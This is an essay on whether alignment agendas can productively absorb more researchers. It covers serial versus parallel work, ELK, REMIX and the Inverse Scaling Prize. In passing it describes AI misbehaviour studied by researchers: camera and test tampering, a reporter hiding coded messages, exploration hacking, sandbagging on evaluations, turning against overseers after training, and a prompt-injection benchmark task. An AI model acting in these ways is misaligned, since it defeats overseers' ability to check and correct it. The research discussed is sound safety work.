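# Which AI alignment research agendas can make good use of more researchers

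## Alignment agendas and what it means for one to absorb researchers

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It makes up a large part of the wider field of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* defines as technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects".

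Alignment researchers use different methods and disagree about where the difficulty lies. Their work divides into agendas, which are lines of research with a shared problem, shared methods and a stated way in which success would reduce risk. Arb Research describes several dozen agendas and estimates that they range from a handful of full-time researchers to well over a hundred. Funders and training programs keep bringing people into the field, but the agendas may not all be able to make equally good use of them.

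### The main agendas

Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some measure how long a task a model can complete without help, some measure its knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, and others check whether it underperforms on purpose when a situation looks like a test. The results help developers and regulators decide which precautions a model already needs.

In red-teaming, researchers try to make a model misbehave, using cleverly worded requests, further training or automated search. Developers can then build defences against the attacks that worked. Red-teaming overlaps with evaluations in practice, because a successful attack also shows what the model will do.

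Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe much of this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. They consider a network understood only when researchers can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

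Breaking a network into parts is hard because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that rewrites the internal activity of the model under study as a sum of a few features from a long list. They hope each feature will stand for something a person can name.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and optimization are. Its researchers want results that hold for any advanced AI, however it is built. For example, they try to prove that certain kinds of aligned system are impossible, or to find conditions that every aligned system must meet.

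Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check without help. Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and training rewards each for exposing errors in the other's case. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend convincingly than false ones when the debaters are capable enough.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published the standard statement of the problem in December 2021.

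*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. No person can work out how to operate this equipment against a skilled robber, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would judge to be good, and carries them out.

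Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. People who see only the footage would approve of either. But the predictor could hardly have predicted what a tampered camera would show unless its calculations accounted for the tampering. Latent knowledge is information like this, which the predictor uses and which would change people's verdict, but which doesn't appear in the footage. ELK is the problem of finding a way to train the model to report it.

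Christiano and colleagues do not think installing more cameras is enough. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat the extra cameras too, and people would still depend on a powerful system whose search may favour plans that fool them.

A more natural first attempt is to attach a question-answering component, the reporter, to the predictor. Developers would train it on easy cases, in which people are sure whether the diamond is there, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. But two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's own model of events into human terms, so after a successful theft it answers that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe, so it answers that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so training on them does not favour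 the translator. Where people have labelled the data wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it copies their mistakes. Developers cannot fix this by adding hard cases to the training data, because nobody has reliable answers for them.

When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC wanted a solution that works in the worst case, meaning a training method to which researchers cannot think of a counterexample even after trying hard.

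Christiano and colleagues admit that the vault is a caricature, but a similar difficulty can arise when developers train a coding model by rewarding it for programs that pass tests. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* that such a model may sometimes tamper with the tests to make them pass, instead of completing the task. A developer who sees only the test results is then in the same position as the person watching the camera.

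### Parallelizable and serial work

Parallelizable work splits into projects that different people can do at the same time with little need for each other's results. Measuring a pollutant in two hundred lakes, for example, is parallelizable. Twenty teams would finish the survey in roughly a twentieth of the time it would take one team, and a team that measures its lakes badly would not delay the others.

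In serial work, each step depends on insight from the one before, so adding people speeds it up only a little. In a long mathematical proof, for example, often nobody knows exactly what the next step should be until someone has found the right intermediate result. Ten more mathematicians may well improve the chance of finding it, but they will not finish the proof ten times sooner. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an argument about alignment on the difference between serial and parallel work.

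Few agendas are wholly serial or wholly parallel. In ELK, for example, Christiano and colleagues conduct their research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a case in which the proposal would fail. The builder then needs a proposal that survives that case. The rounds are serial because each starts from the counterexample that ended the one before, but many people can act as builder at once within a round. ARC hoped to explain its research in enough detail that readers "could start to do it themselves".

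The experimental work around ELK is easier to divide among researchers. Roger and colleagues built four datasets, including one of short Python programs that may or may not remove a diamond from a vault, and published the data and code. Anyone with a new technique for detecting tampering can test it on these datasets independently. A good result on them may not carry over to the original problem, however, and this affects what we should mean when we say that an agenda has room for more people.

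### Three senses of absorbing researchers

An agenda might be said to absorb researchers if organizations have the money and posts to employ them, if the new researchers publish papers, or if they bring the agenda's own problem closer to a solution. These outcomes often occur together, but not always.

Headcount mostly reflects what funders and employers were willing to pay for. Papers at least show that people produced something, but their number also depends on how easily an agenda's results fit into a paper. Arb Research lists 57 outputs for red-teaming and 10 for agent foundations, and acknowledges that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind people can already write papers about. Comparing the two counts is therefore a poor way to judge which group made more progress on its problem.

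A long list of papers also doesn't guarantee that a method works. The same review by Arb Research lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, the heading that covers sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so many people had evidently found something to publish on. But one of the critiques listed there is a Google DeepMind team's report of negative results on practical tasks, after which the team made SAE research a lower priority.

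An alignment agenda absorbs researchers productively if adding them leads to more progress on its own problem, not just more papers. That progress is the only test of whether more people should join, because the reason to fund the work is that solving the problem would reduce risk. Researchers who publish papers without making progress on the problem also give up other work they could have done, and neither the headcount nor the publication list reflects that loss.

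Progress in this sense is much harder to measure than posts or publications. Entries in Arb Research's review typically give a theory of how the agenda would reduce risk, some of its researchers, its critics, an estimate of its size and a list of outputs. They don't measure how far the agenda has come, and for most agendas it is hard to see what such a measure would be. Sharkey and colleagues at least propose a standard for interpretability, which is successfully predicting or controlling a network's behaviour. Progress in agent foundations is harder to measure because much of the work is finding out what the right question is.

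Where a numerical measure of progress exists, it usually measures a stand-in for the problem. Roger and colleagues score a detection technique by how often it ranks a genuine success above a faked one, which gives others a clear score to beat. But the team constructed the faked successes themselves, for simplicity, and no AI system had learned to tamper during training. A higher score is progress on the benchmark and perhaps, to some unknown extent, on ELK.

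In ARC's approach, a counterexample that rules out a promising training method is progress, even though it leaves the field with one fewer method. An outside observer could easily mistake a year of such results for a lack of progress.

It is also hard to tell how much new researchers contribute to an agenda, because people tend to join agendas that are already making progress. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more broadly, which they named emergent misalignment. Arb Research describes the resulting agenda as a new one that quickly led to a stream of exciting work. The newcomers presumably produced some of that progress. It is equally plausible that an unusually fruitful finding drew them in, and that the same number of people would have achieved far less on another problem. Separating these effects would require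 knowing what the agenda would have achieved without the newcomers.

### From fellowship to job

Much of the available evidence comes from how people enter the field. Newcomers often have a background in computer science, mathematics or physics, or some years of software engineering, and have studied alignment on their own or in an introductory course. A common next step is a fellowship, a funded placement of a few weeks or months. The best-known program, MATS, matches fellows with mentors, who are experienced researchers in a particular agenda. Theoretical research has fellowships too, such as Dovetail, and Arb Research's entry on agent foundations includes a retrospective on it.

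The mentor typically suggests or approves a project, meets the fellow regularly and helps turn the results into a paper or a public write-up. The fellow then uses that work and the mentor's recommendation to apply for a job at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute. Some fellows do a doctorate or start an organization instead. Not everyone takes this route, and a strong machine learning engineer may join a safety team directly.

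A fellowship project has to produce results within months, which favors work that divides into short, separate pieces over work that takes years of study. Records of successful fellows may therefore overstate how well easily divided agendas can absorb researchers. The number of fellowship places depends on mentor capacity, meaning how many newcomers an agenda's senior researchers can supervise before the quality of the work falls. Five experienced researchers may be unable to supervise twenty beginners, even if the agenda's problem would divide neatly among them.

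### The kinds of evidence

Nobody appears to have assigned researchers to agendas at random and compared the progress some years later, which would answer the question directly. The existing evidence is less direct and starts with arguments about the structure of the work, which give reasons to expect that some problems can be divided among many people and others cannot. Open calls and group programs come closest to testing those expectations, because many people took up a problem at the same time.

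The histories of single agendas come next, covering interpretability, evaluations and red-teaming, agent foundations, and finally ELK and debate. They are more detailed than evidence from a contest, but seldom show what would have happened with fewer people. Headcounts and studies of problem choice follow, as evidence on whether easily divided work draws researchers away from more important work. Interviews about mentoring and evidence from hiring then show where experienced people see shortages, although employers report the shortages that affect their own organizations. Tests of AI agents as researchers come last. If such agents take over the easily divided work first, an agenda that can use many more people today may need far fewer in a few years.

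## Arguments about which research can be divided among many people

Nate Soares first made his argument about serial and parallel work in 2022, in reply to researchers who were making AI systems more capable. Some of them said their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. Soares objected that they were ignoring calendar time. Work that brings powerful AI closer leaves fewer years for alignment research, and he thinks part of that research depends more on having enough years than on having enough people.

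In Soares's toy model, it takes 1,000 person-years to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. Of those person-years, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He finds it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, a tenth of whom do the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years form four chunks, and each chunk takes 25 years however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but research that brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 divisible person-years.

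Soares thinks research is easier to divide among many people the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. Thousands of people can observe a model at once. He can imagine that many people working out how it thinks if they had good enough tools for looking inside it, although he doubts this will happen in practice. Theories of minds and optimization are much harder to divide, because researchers first need the right concepts. He compares such work to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basics. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers has to be trained in a half-right framework before anyone can see what is wrong with it.

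He considers agent foundations much more serial than most alignment work. He also calls it neglected and would like a larger network of researchers working on it, though he is too pessimistic about it to want everyone working on it. So even in his view, a serial agenda can use more researchers.

Soares's second argument is that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He thinks this doesn't happen in alignment because each able newcomer tends to start a new direction, which adds another agenda to the field without speeding up the existing ones.

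This argument depends heavily on who counts as able. If researchers count as able only when they have founded a direction, the sample excludes people who join an existing agenda and speed it up, and the conclusion follows almost automatically. The observation is more informative about theory, where researchers often disagree about what the problem is and so have little use for each other's results.

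### Replies to Soares

Several people replied that real agendas don't separate so cleanly. One of them argued that many interpretability researchers can study different parts of a network at the same time, but that the field first had to find out how to interpret transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Discoveries of that kind build on each other, and they also require suitable networks to study. People can interpret most of the patterns that a large network learns from photographs, but can make little sense of those that a small network learns from handwritten digits. More capable models may therefore both speed up some serial research and leave less time for it.

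Another reply concerned scalable oversight, a group of supervision methods that includes debate. If these methods work, they often make models more capable too, so by Soares's accounting they use up serial time. But for some agendas, they are the main route to alignment. Whether developing them is a good use of that time depends on which agenda is right, which cannot be determined from the distinction between serial and parallel work.

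A more basic objection is that alignment may not need a complete theory. Researchers might develop a rough craft that is good enough for the next generation of AI systems, use those systems to improve the craft, and repeat. In that case, the 25-year chunks of serial work may not exist. The objection is conditional on the craft staying ahead of capabilities, which is more plausible if AI progress is gradual than if it is sudden. This seems to be the most important disagreement in the exchange, because Soares's conclusion depends on the serial work being necessary.

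Critics also pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, which may be unusually serial. Engineering seems easier to divide, and one critic cited faster technological progress during wartime as evidence. A defender of Soares answered that he chose these examples deliberately, because nobody yet knows, even in principle, what aligning a very capable system would involve, so alignment is not yet an engineering problem. The defender argued that once someone has worked that out, many engineers could implement and improve the solution in parallel.

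If the defender is right, the number of people an agenda can use will change as it matures. For example, an agenda that has no work for twenty newcomers this year might need two hundred after one good result.

### Dividing a theoretical problem on purpose

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tried to bring about such a change. Under the research agenda that its alignment team published in 2025, researchers first sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The sketch breaks the main claim into smaller ones and shows which of them nobody can yet support. Researchers then turn those gaps into separate problems, preferably ones that specialists in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, can recognize as part of their field.

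The team's main example is debate. To trust a system trained with debate, a developer would have to show that the system has learned to play the debate game well, that good play leads to correct answers, that the system behaves similarly after deployment, and that answering correctly most of the time is enough for safety. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team hopes to turn such assumptions into precise theoretical statements or clean evaluations that many people can work on in parallel.

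Separate groups can work on the claim that the system has learned to play the debate game well. A model might avoid trying some strategies during training so that training never rewards them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training would then appear to have finished when it hadn't. One group could look for mathematical conditions that rule this out, while another searches the model's internals for signs of inputs that would make it behave badly. Neither group needs the other's results, and the people designing the debate game can meanwhile assume that somebody will solve the problem.

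UK AISI claims that there are already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists. It says that most of these problems can be worked on without progress on the others, and that a newcomer can understand them without knowing the full safety case. If this is true, theoretical work doesn't always have to be done one step after another.

The number warrants caution because the team was looking for researchers to fund, and it admits that many problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on. Some problems also matter more than others. In some versions of debate, a dishonest debater can construct an argument so convoluted that an honest one would need an impractical amount of computation to refute it. Unless someone solves this problem, solutions to the others may not be enough to make the case for debate. Pfau hopes that the same problems would remain important if another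 oversight method replaced debate, so that some of the work would still be useful.

Debate was also easier to break into separate problems because theorists could start from the rules of a game. UK AISI's success in listing debate's problems is therefore weak evidence that anyone could do the same for agent foundations, where researchers are still looking for the definitions.

### Room for people as a merit of an agenda

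Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 for an agenda partly because many people could work on it. She proposed studying how people could train existing models to do their best at tasks where the models could outperform them and there is no simple scoring rule, such as giving health advice. In one version, called sandwiching, the model is more capable than a group of novices but less capable than a group of experts, and researchers try to help the novices give training feedback as good as the experts'. Each task can be its own project, so one team might help non-programmers train a coding model while another helps people who speak only English train a translation model.

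Cotra thought that room for growth was maybe the most important advantage of this work over other alignment research. She thought the supply of tasks would grow with the AI industry, so the agenda could absorb a constant share of all machine learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%. She guessed that a strong software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and start contributing. A lead researcher with good judgment could direct several people who mostly did engineering, dealt with contractors and solved practical problems. Conceptual research, by contrast, often seemed to her to require a particular kind of inspiration or taste.

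Her argument is more about people than money. Money matters mainly because funders would find it easier to tell whether a paper was progress. She also noted that only a few organizations offered jobs of this kind, which she called a big bottleneck. She therefore did not assume that an agenda with enough problems to work on would also have enough jobs.

An agenda can have room for many people without being important, and Cotra argued separately that the work would reduce risk. She conceded that her projects did not specifically address a model that behaves well in training and later turns against its overseers, but argued that no similarly tractable and scalable work addressed this directly either. This is a fair reply when deciding where a hundred people should work, but it is less convincing for one person with an unusual talent for theory, who doesn't need an agenda that scales.

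Paul Christiano's view at the time, as Cotra reported it, fits this distinction. He considered the work among the best of the highly scalable kinds of alignment research, but thought his own conceptual work was a better use of his time.

Cotra also doubted that joining a less crowded area is always better. The first people in an area have nobody to learn from, nobody to hire and no audience that can act on their results. She thought that for most researchers, the value of joining an area rises as it fills up and falls only later. The exceptions are a few innovators who do their best work starting something from nothing, and Soares may have had these researchers in mind when he said that newcomers don't stack.

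### What makes work divisible

These arguments suggest several conditions that make research easier to divide. One is that researchers can state its problems separately. UK AISI's problem of "eliciting bad contexts" meets this condition. The task is to find inputs on which a model would behave badly, given that it behaves well on those tested so far. Someone who studies the insides of networks can work on this without knowing much about debate or having to explain the whole network.

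Research is also easier to divide among many people if a stranger can check the results. In red-teaming, anyone with access to the model can repeat an attack and see whether it works. There is no comparable test for a new definition of agency. Readers have to know the problem well to judge whether the definition helps, and even experts may disagree. Adding people to this kind of work also gives a few experts more to read.

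Training time limits how quickly an agenda can grow. Sandwiching projects need engineers, who can be useful within a year if Cotra is right. She thought few people understood Christiano's conceptual agenda well enough to design good projects from it, and that anyone testing his ideas would do best to work closely with him. The growth of such an agenda is limited by how much time its originator has to explain it.

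Shared tools save new researchers from repeating the same setup work. Experiments on human feedback, for example, need recruited judges, tested instructions and ways of combining conflicting ratings. If a platform provides all of these, the next team can start on its own research question.

Finally, researchers must be able to combine their results. Tests of a model's hacking skills and its knowledge of biology combine well because each covers a different part of what the model can do. Ten rival definitions of agency don't, since researchers may have to discard nine of them. Work can meet the other conditions but not this one. For example, a hundred sandwiching projects could each succeed on their own task without producing a technique that works on the next.

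### A ceiling on useful research effort

Economists usually assume that added researchers bring diminishing returns, but that the returns never stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how far AI could speed up technological progress, uses a formula of this type:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the technology level $A$. $S$ is the number of researchers, and $\alpha$ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent $\beta$ determines how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and $\lambda$ determines how much added researchers speed it up. With $\lambda = 3/4$, the value used there, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and ten times as many make it about 5.6 times as fast. Under this equation, a large enough workforce could reach any speed.

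The same analysis raises the possibility that a growing workforce takes the most divisible tasks first, so each next task is harder to divide. In alignment, judging by an agenda's first newcomers would then overestimate how much later ones can add.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, rejects the assumption that returns never stop. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. He proposes that effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the capacity to divide, carry out, coordinate and integrate the work. In symbols,

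$$E = \min(R, P)$$

where $R$ is the raw input, such as the number of researchers, and $P$ is the number whom the field can use at once. When $R$ exceeds $P$, further people add nothing until somebody raises $P$.

$P$ is limited because experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and because researchers have to avoid duplicating each other, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Duplication is especially wasteful in research, because a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Trammell treats raising $P$ as a research problem in its own right. UK AISI's safety case sketches are an attempt to raise $P$ for alignment theory.

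He wrote about automated researchers, whose numbers might grow extremely fast. He thinks that, in past technology, a shortage of research input has typically mattered more than a shortage of ways to divide the research. This counts against assuming that small alignment agendas already have as many researchers as they can use. But his judgment is about technology in general, which includes a great deal of engineering, and it may not hold for an agenda whose researchers are still looking for its basic concepts.

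An example with invented numbers shows the ceiling's effect. Suppose an agenda has ten researchers and 40 separable open problems, each of which takes one person a year. The ten would need four years, and adding 20 people would reduce that to two. The 30 researchers would solve 30 problems in the first year, leaving ten for the second. $P$ would then be ten, and 20 people would have nothing to do unless the solved problems had led to new ones.

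Ten newcomers would have been enough to finish by the same date, because 20 researchers can solve 20 problems in each of the two years. The other ten only make some results available earlier. If the senior researchers cannot supervise 20 newcomers, $P$ is lower from the start.

Now suppose an agenda has three researchers and one central concept that nobody has defined. Each researcher is trying a different approach. If 20 newcomers join these approaches as assistants, $R$ rises from 3 to 23 while $P$ stays at 3. Progress may even slow, because the original three have to teach the newcomers.

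The newcomers could instead start their own approaches, as Soares says able newcomers tend to do. Suppose that each approach takes ten years and has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 6% with three approaches and about 37% with 23. The extra people make success about six times as likely, even though each approach still takes ten years. The fact that adding researchers to an approach doesn't speed it up is therefore a poor reason to keep them out of an agenda.

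This calculation favors the newcomers by assuming that the approaches are independent. If everyone learned the subject from the same three people, many of the approaches would fail because of the same mistakes. The agenda would gain more from people with different ideas, although they may also be the hardest for its senior researchers to train or assess. If powerful AI arrives in eight years, none of the 23 approaches will be finished in time.

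### Proposals for speeding up serial work

In an online discussion that followed Soares's argument, someone asked how to parallelize theoretical work that seems inherently serial. One suggestion was to relieve the best theorists of all other tasks, including cooking and mowing the lawn. If this gave them six good hours a day instead of five, work that would have taken 25 years would take about 21, provided that insight depends on hours worked rather than years of reflection. That gain is worthwhile, but it is limited by the number of chores a theorist can hand off.

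Other suggestions were to hire experts or tutors who could answer a theorist's questions about subjects such as a branch of higher mathematics. This would use more people productively and shorten the years of preparation, but it could not supply a concept that no expert has yet.

Participants also proposed putting theorists in closer contact so they could test ideas on each other. One participant guessed, from experience in academia, that there is between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance that two competent researchers will see a new problem the same way and get on well enough to make each other more productive. He was therefore not surprised that about ten new researchers had produced no such match.

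If those odds are right, the size of the group matters a great deal. Ten people form 45 pairs, so even the higher odds give only about a one-in-five chance of a good match. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, which would contain about five to 25 good matches. This is an argument for bringing more people into serial work, if they can find each other. But it rests on one person's guess, and real groups are not random samples, because researchers seek out colleagues who think as they do.

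The same participant proposed a hundred or even a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed. A hundred independent teams with a 1% chance each would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Another participant pointed out that this runs many serial attempts side by side rather than parallelizing the work. A hundred teams would require 400 people, most of whom would end up with nothing. He also hoped that AI assistants could speed up individual researchers, which would shorten each attempt rather than add more attempts.

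### Quantities that nobody has measured

Soares's conclusion depends on numbers he chose for illustration. If the serial chunks took 20 years instead of 25, the work would still finish in time even if AGI arrived in 24 years rather than 26. He says his real view is more complicated than the toy model, but a more complicated model would still depend on the length of the longest chain of steps, which nobody knows for any alignment agenda. UK AISI's tenfold growth and Cotra's 1% or 5% are also estimates, made by people who wanted the work to expand.

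Researchers also can't be sure in advance which work is serial. A problem may look indivisible only because nobody has yet found a good way to split it, as theoretical work on debate might have looked before somebody sketched a safety case. Other problems may seem easy to divide until researchers try to combine the results.

Trammell says economists and forecasters have barely studied how far research can run in parallel. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Experimenters could then see when added agents begin to duplicate each other's work, but they would have to separate this effect from the tendency of any problem to get harder as researchers solve its easier parts.

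If an alignment agenda grows from ten researchers to fifty and progress per person falls, the newcomers may be getting in each other's way, or the easy problems may have run out. An experiment like Trammell's could distinguish these two effects in agendas where a score measures progress. Agent foundations, which Soares considers the most serial work, has no such score, so the experiment would be hardest to run there.

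## Open calls and group programs: what happened when many people joined at once

Between January 2022 and the following winter, three groups of alignment researchers each asked many people to work on one problem at the same time. ARC offered prizes for ideas about ELK. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, invited a few dozen people to study the internals of a language model. A team mostly from New York University and FAR AI ran a public contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse. The organizers wanted results and recruits, and did not set out to measure how research scales. But the number of people working on each problem rose within weeks, so the events are rough tests of what adding researchers does.

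### The ELK prize

ARC asked for a way to train a reporter to answer honestly whether the diamond is really there. Entrants could prepare by reading the ELK report, which describes the counterexamples to ARC's own attempts. A proposal won a prize if ARC thought it handled every counterexample listed so far, even if ARC could then think of a new one.

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most entries explored approaches its researchers had already considered, and ARC said it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

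One common proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with another task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help because they carry information about that state. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could pass on even more information by hiding a code in its wording. Some entrants had expected this and limited the possible answers or required them to be consistent with each other. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its code in facts people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. This reply needed a more pessimistic assumption about what a reporter could do, so proposals that forced ARC to make that assumption won prizes. Proposals that the simpler code could defeat got an honorable mention.

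The best proposals advanced ARC's builder and breaker game by a step. But ARC planned to publish the proposals and its counterexamples only after the deadline, so most entrants could not respond and play another round.

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, reached prize level in 20 to 30 hours, by his own estimate. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had talked about AI safety at length with Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, and ARC gave him feedback on a first batch of ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his proposals would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He thought he had achieved his goal of understanding the report well enough to nitpick it. But he was not excited about the proposals as progress on alignment, so reaching prize level in his case was better evidence that he understood the problem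 than that he had helped solve it.

The first-round results also allow a crude comparison of early and late entries. ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in that round and paid $70,000, or about $2,300 per proposal. If the final total includes this money, the remaining 167 proposals earned about $1,200 each. Later entrants may have increasingly repeated ideas ARC had already seen, or the best-prepared people may have entered first. ARC also acknowledged that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

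When ARC published the results, its researcher Mark Xu said in the discussion that he still saw rapid progress on ELK. After about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick, and he put the chance that a complete worst-case solution was possible at perhaps one in three. He did not say how much of this progress came from the contest.

### REMIX

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research ran a month-long program called REMIX to extend its interpretability research to a larger group working in parallel. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people and paid them. Participants needed to know Python and linear algebra, but not interpretability. Redwood planned for them to learn its tools in the first week by reproducing some of its earlier results, then to investigate in small groups how a language model, probably GPT-2-small, produces particular behaviors.

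Redwood had already done this for one behavior. Given a prompt like "Bob and Alice went to the store, and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2-small predicts that the next word is "Bob". Redwood's researchers had located the parts of the network responsible for this and described what each one does. They hoped REMIX would produce many more such explanations and show whether different models do the same thing in similar ways.

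Until then, Redwood had thought that a large group would produce unreliable work, because nobody had a clear standard for judging a proposed explanation. It believed it had found one in causal scrubbing, a method that automatically turns an explanation into an extensive set of tests. Roughly, it replaces activity inside the model that should not matter if the explanation is right, then checks whether the model's behavior stays the same. The tests can show that an explanation is wrong, but not that it is right. Redwood planned to require the method for all serious research in the program, and expected this to make reviewing participants' work much faster.

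From the start, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, thought the research would probably be worth its cost but found it strange to expect a large group to make progress together. He therefore also valued the program as a way to train people and to practice running large projects. Redwood had chosen its example behaviors because they looked easy to explain, an approach he called "streetlight interpretability". He thought it plausible that more explanations of this kind would become less useful after about ten more projects, the number that forty people in groups of four would complete in a single program.

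Redwood's page on the program describes the kinds of research it wanted but lists no results, so it is harder to establish what the participants found. Critics outside Redwood later wrote that many of the projects had too little mentoring and failed in avoidable ways. This is weak evidence because they relied on private conversations, but a shortage of mentors would not be surprising in a program that brought in more newcomers than Redwood had researchers.

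In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt later explained how they lost confidence in the research itself. Redwood had used causal scrubbing to score explanations that people had already proposed, and the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt had also tried to work out how small models choose between "is" and "was", but he found many small heuristics that he could not summarize simply.

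Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Shlegeris remembers wondering whether the work made sense during a week's break in an interpretability bootcamp around December 2022. They now think Redwood should not have done interpretability at that time, and wish they had instead thought harder about how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would require.

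This is a judgment on the agenda, and it doesn't settle whether a large group can do such work efficiently. Causal scrubbing may well have made explanations easier to check, as Redwood had hoped, but it also showed that existing explanations were worse than people had thought. That weakened the case for producing many more of them.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at tasks as developers train them with more computing power. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest to find tasks that models get worse at instead, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They were interested in such cases because training a model to predict text might teach it some kinds of bad behavior, which would then be worse in larger models.

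The contest ran in two rounds from June to October 2022. Each entrant had to submit at least 300 test examples with correct answers, explain why the task mattered, and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. First-round entrants received reviews and results from additional models and could improve their tasks for the second round.

After the first round, the organizers wrote in *Inverse Scaling Prize* that they were pleased with the number of submissions. McKenzie and colleagues count 99 submissions in total, including revised resubmissions. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* reports over 80 unique submissions.

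The organizers offered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded 11 third prizes and nothing higher. They found none of the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would have justified the grand prize. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many tasks showed inverse scaling but did not compellingly demonstrate real-world harm.

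In one winning task, Memo Trap, a model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the sentence ends in "heavy". Larger models more often write "fonder", presumably because they have learned the familiar saying better. In another, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In all the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question describes a bad bet that happened to win, and larger models more often call it the right decision.

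Several of these trends soon reversed. Researchers at Google tested the winning tasks on PaLM, a larger model series. McKenzie and colleagues counted seven of the 11 tasks on which performance began to improve again at the largest sizes, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which reported the tests, warns that this does not mean the tasks are solved, because on many of them the largest model still did only about as well as the smallest, or worse. Four tasks continued to show inverse scaling under the standard test conditions.

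GPT-4's results were also mixed. It did well on Hindsight Neglect and on one task each in formal logic and simple algebra, but McKenzie and colleagues found it less accurate on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. The task closest to a practical danger was Prompt Injection, in which a model has to repeat or capitalize a text without obeying instructions hidden inside it. As models grew, they first improved at this and then got worse. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the results mainly show how quickly a finding about one generation can change with the next.

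The contest's winning tasks did help researchers discover that scaling trends can reverse in either direction, which the organizers had not asked for. Such reversals make it harder to predict a large model's behavior from smaller ones. The finding is useful to anyone who relies on these predictions for safety, but it isn't the kind of dangerous flaw the organizers had hoped to find.

### How much people duplicated each other

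Duplication was clearest in the ELK prize. The 16 strategies that ARC describes in its results cover about 90% of the proposals. That is an average of about 11 proposals per strategy, although many entrants combined several strategies. Once ARC had a counterexample to a strategy, a tenth proposal of the same kind usually added little.

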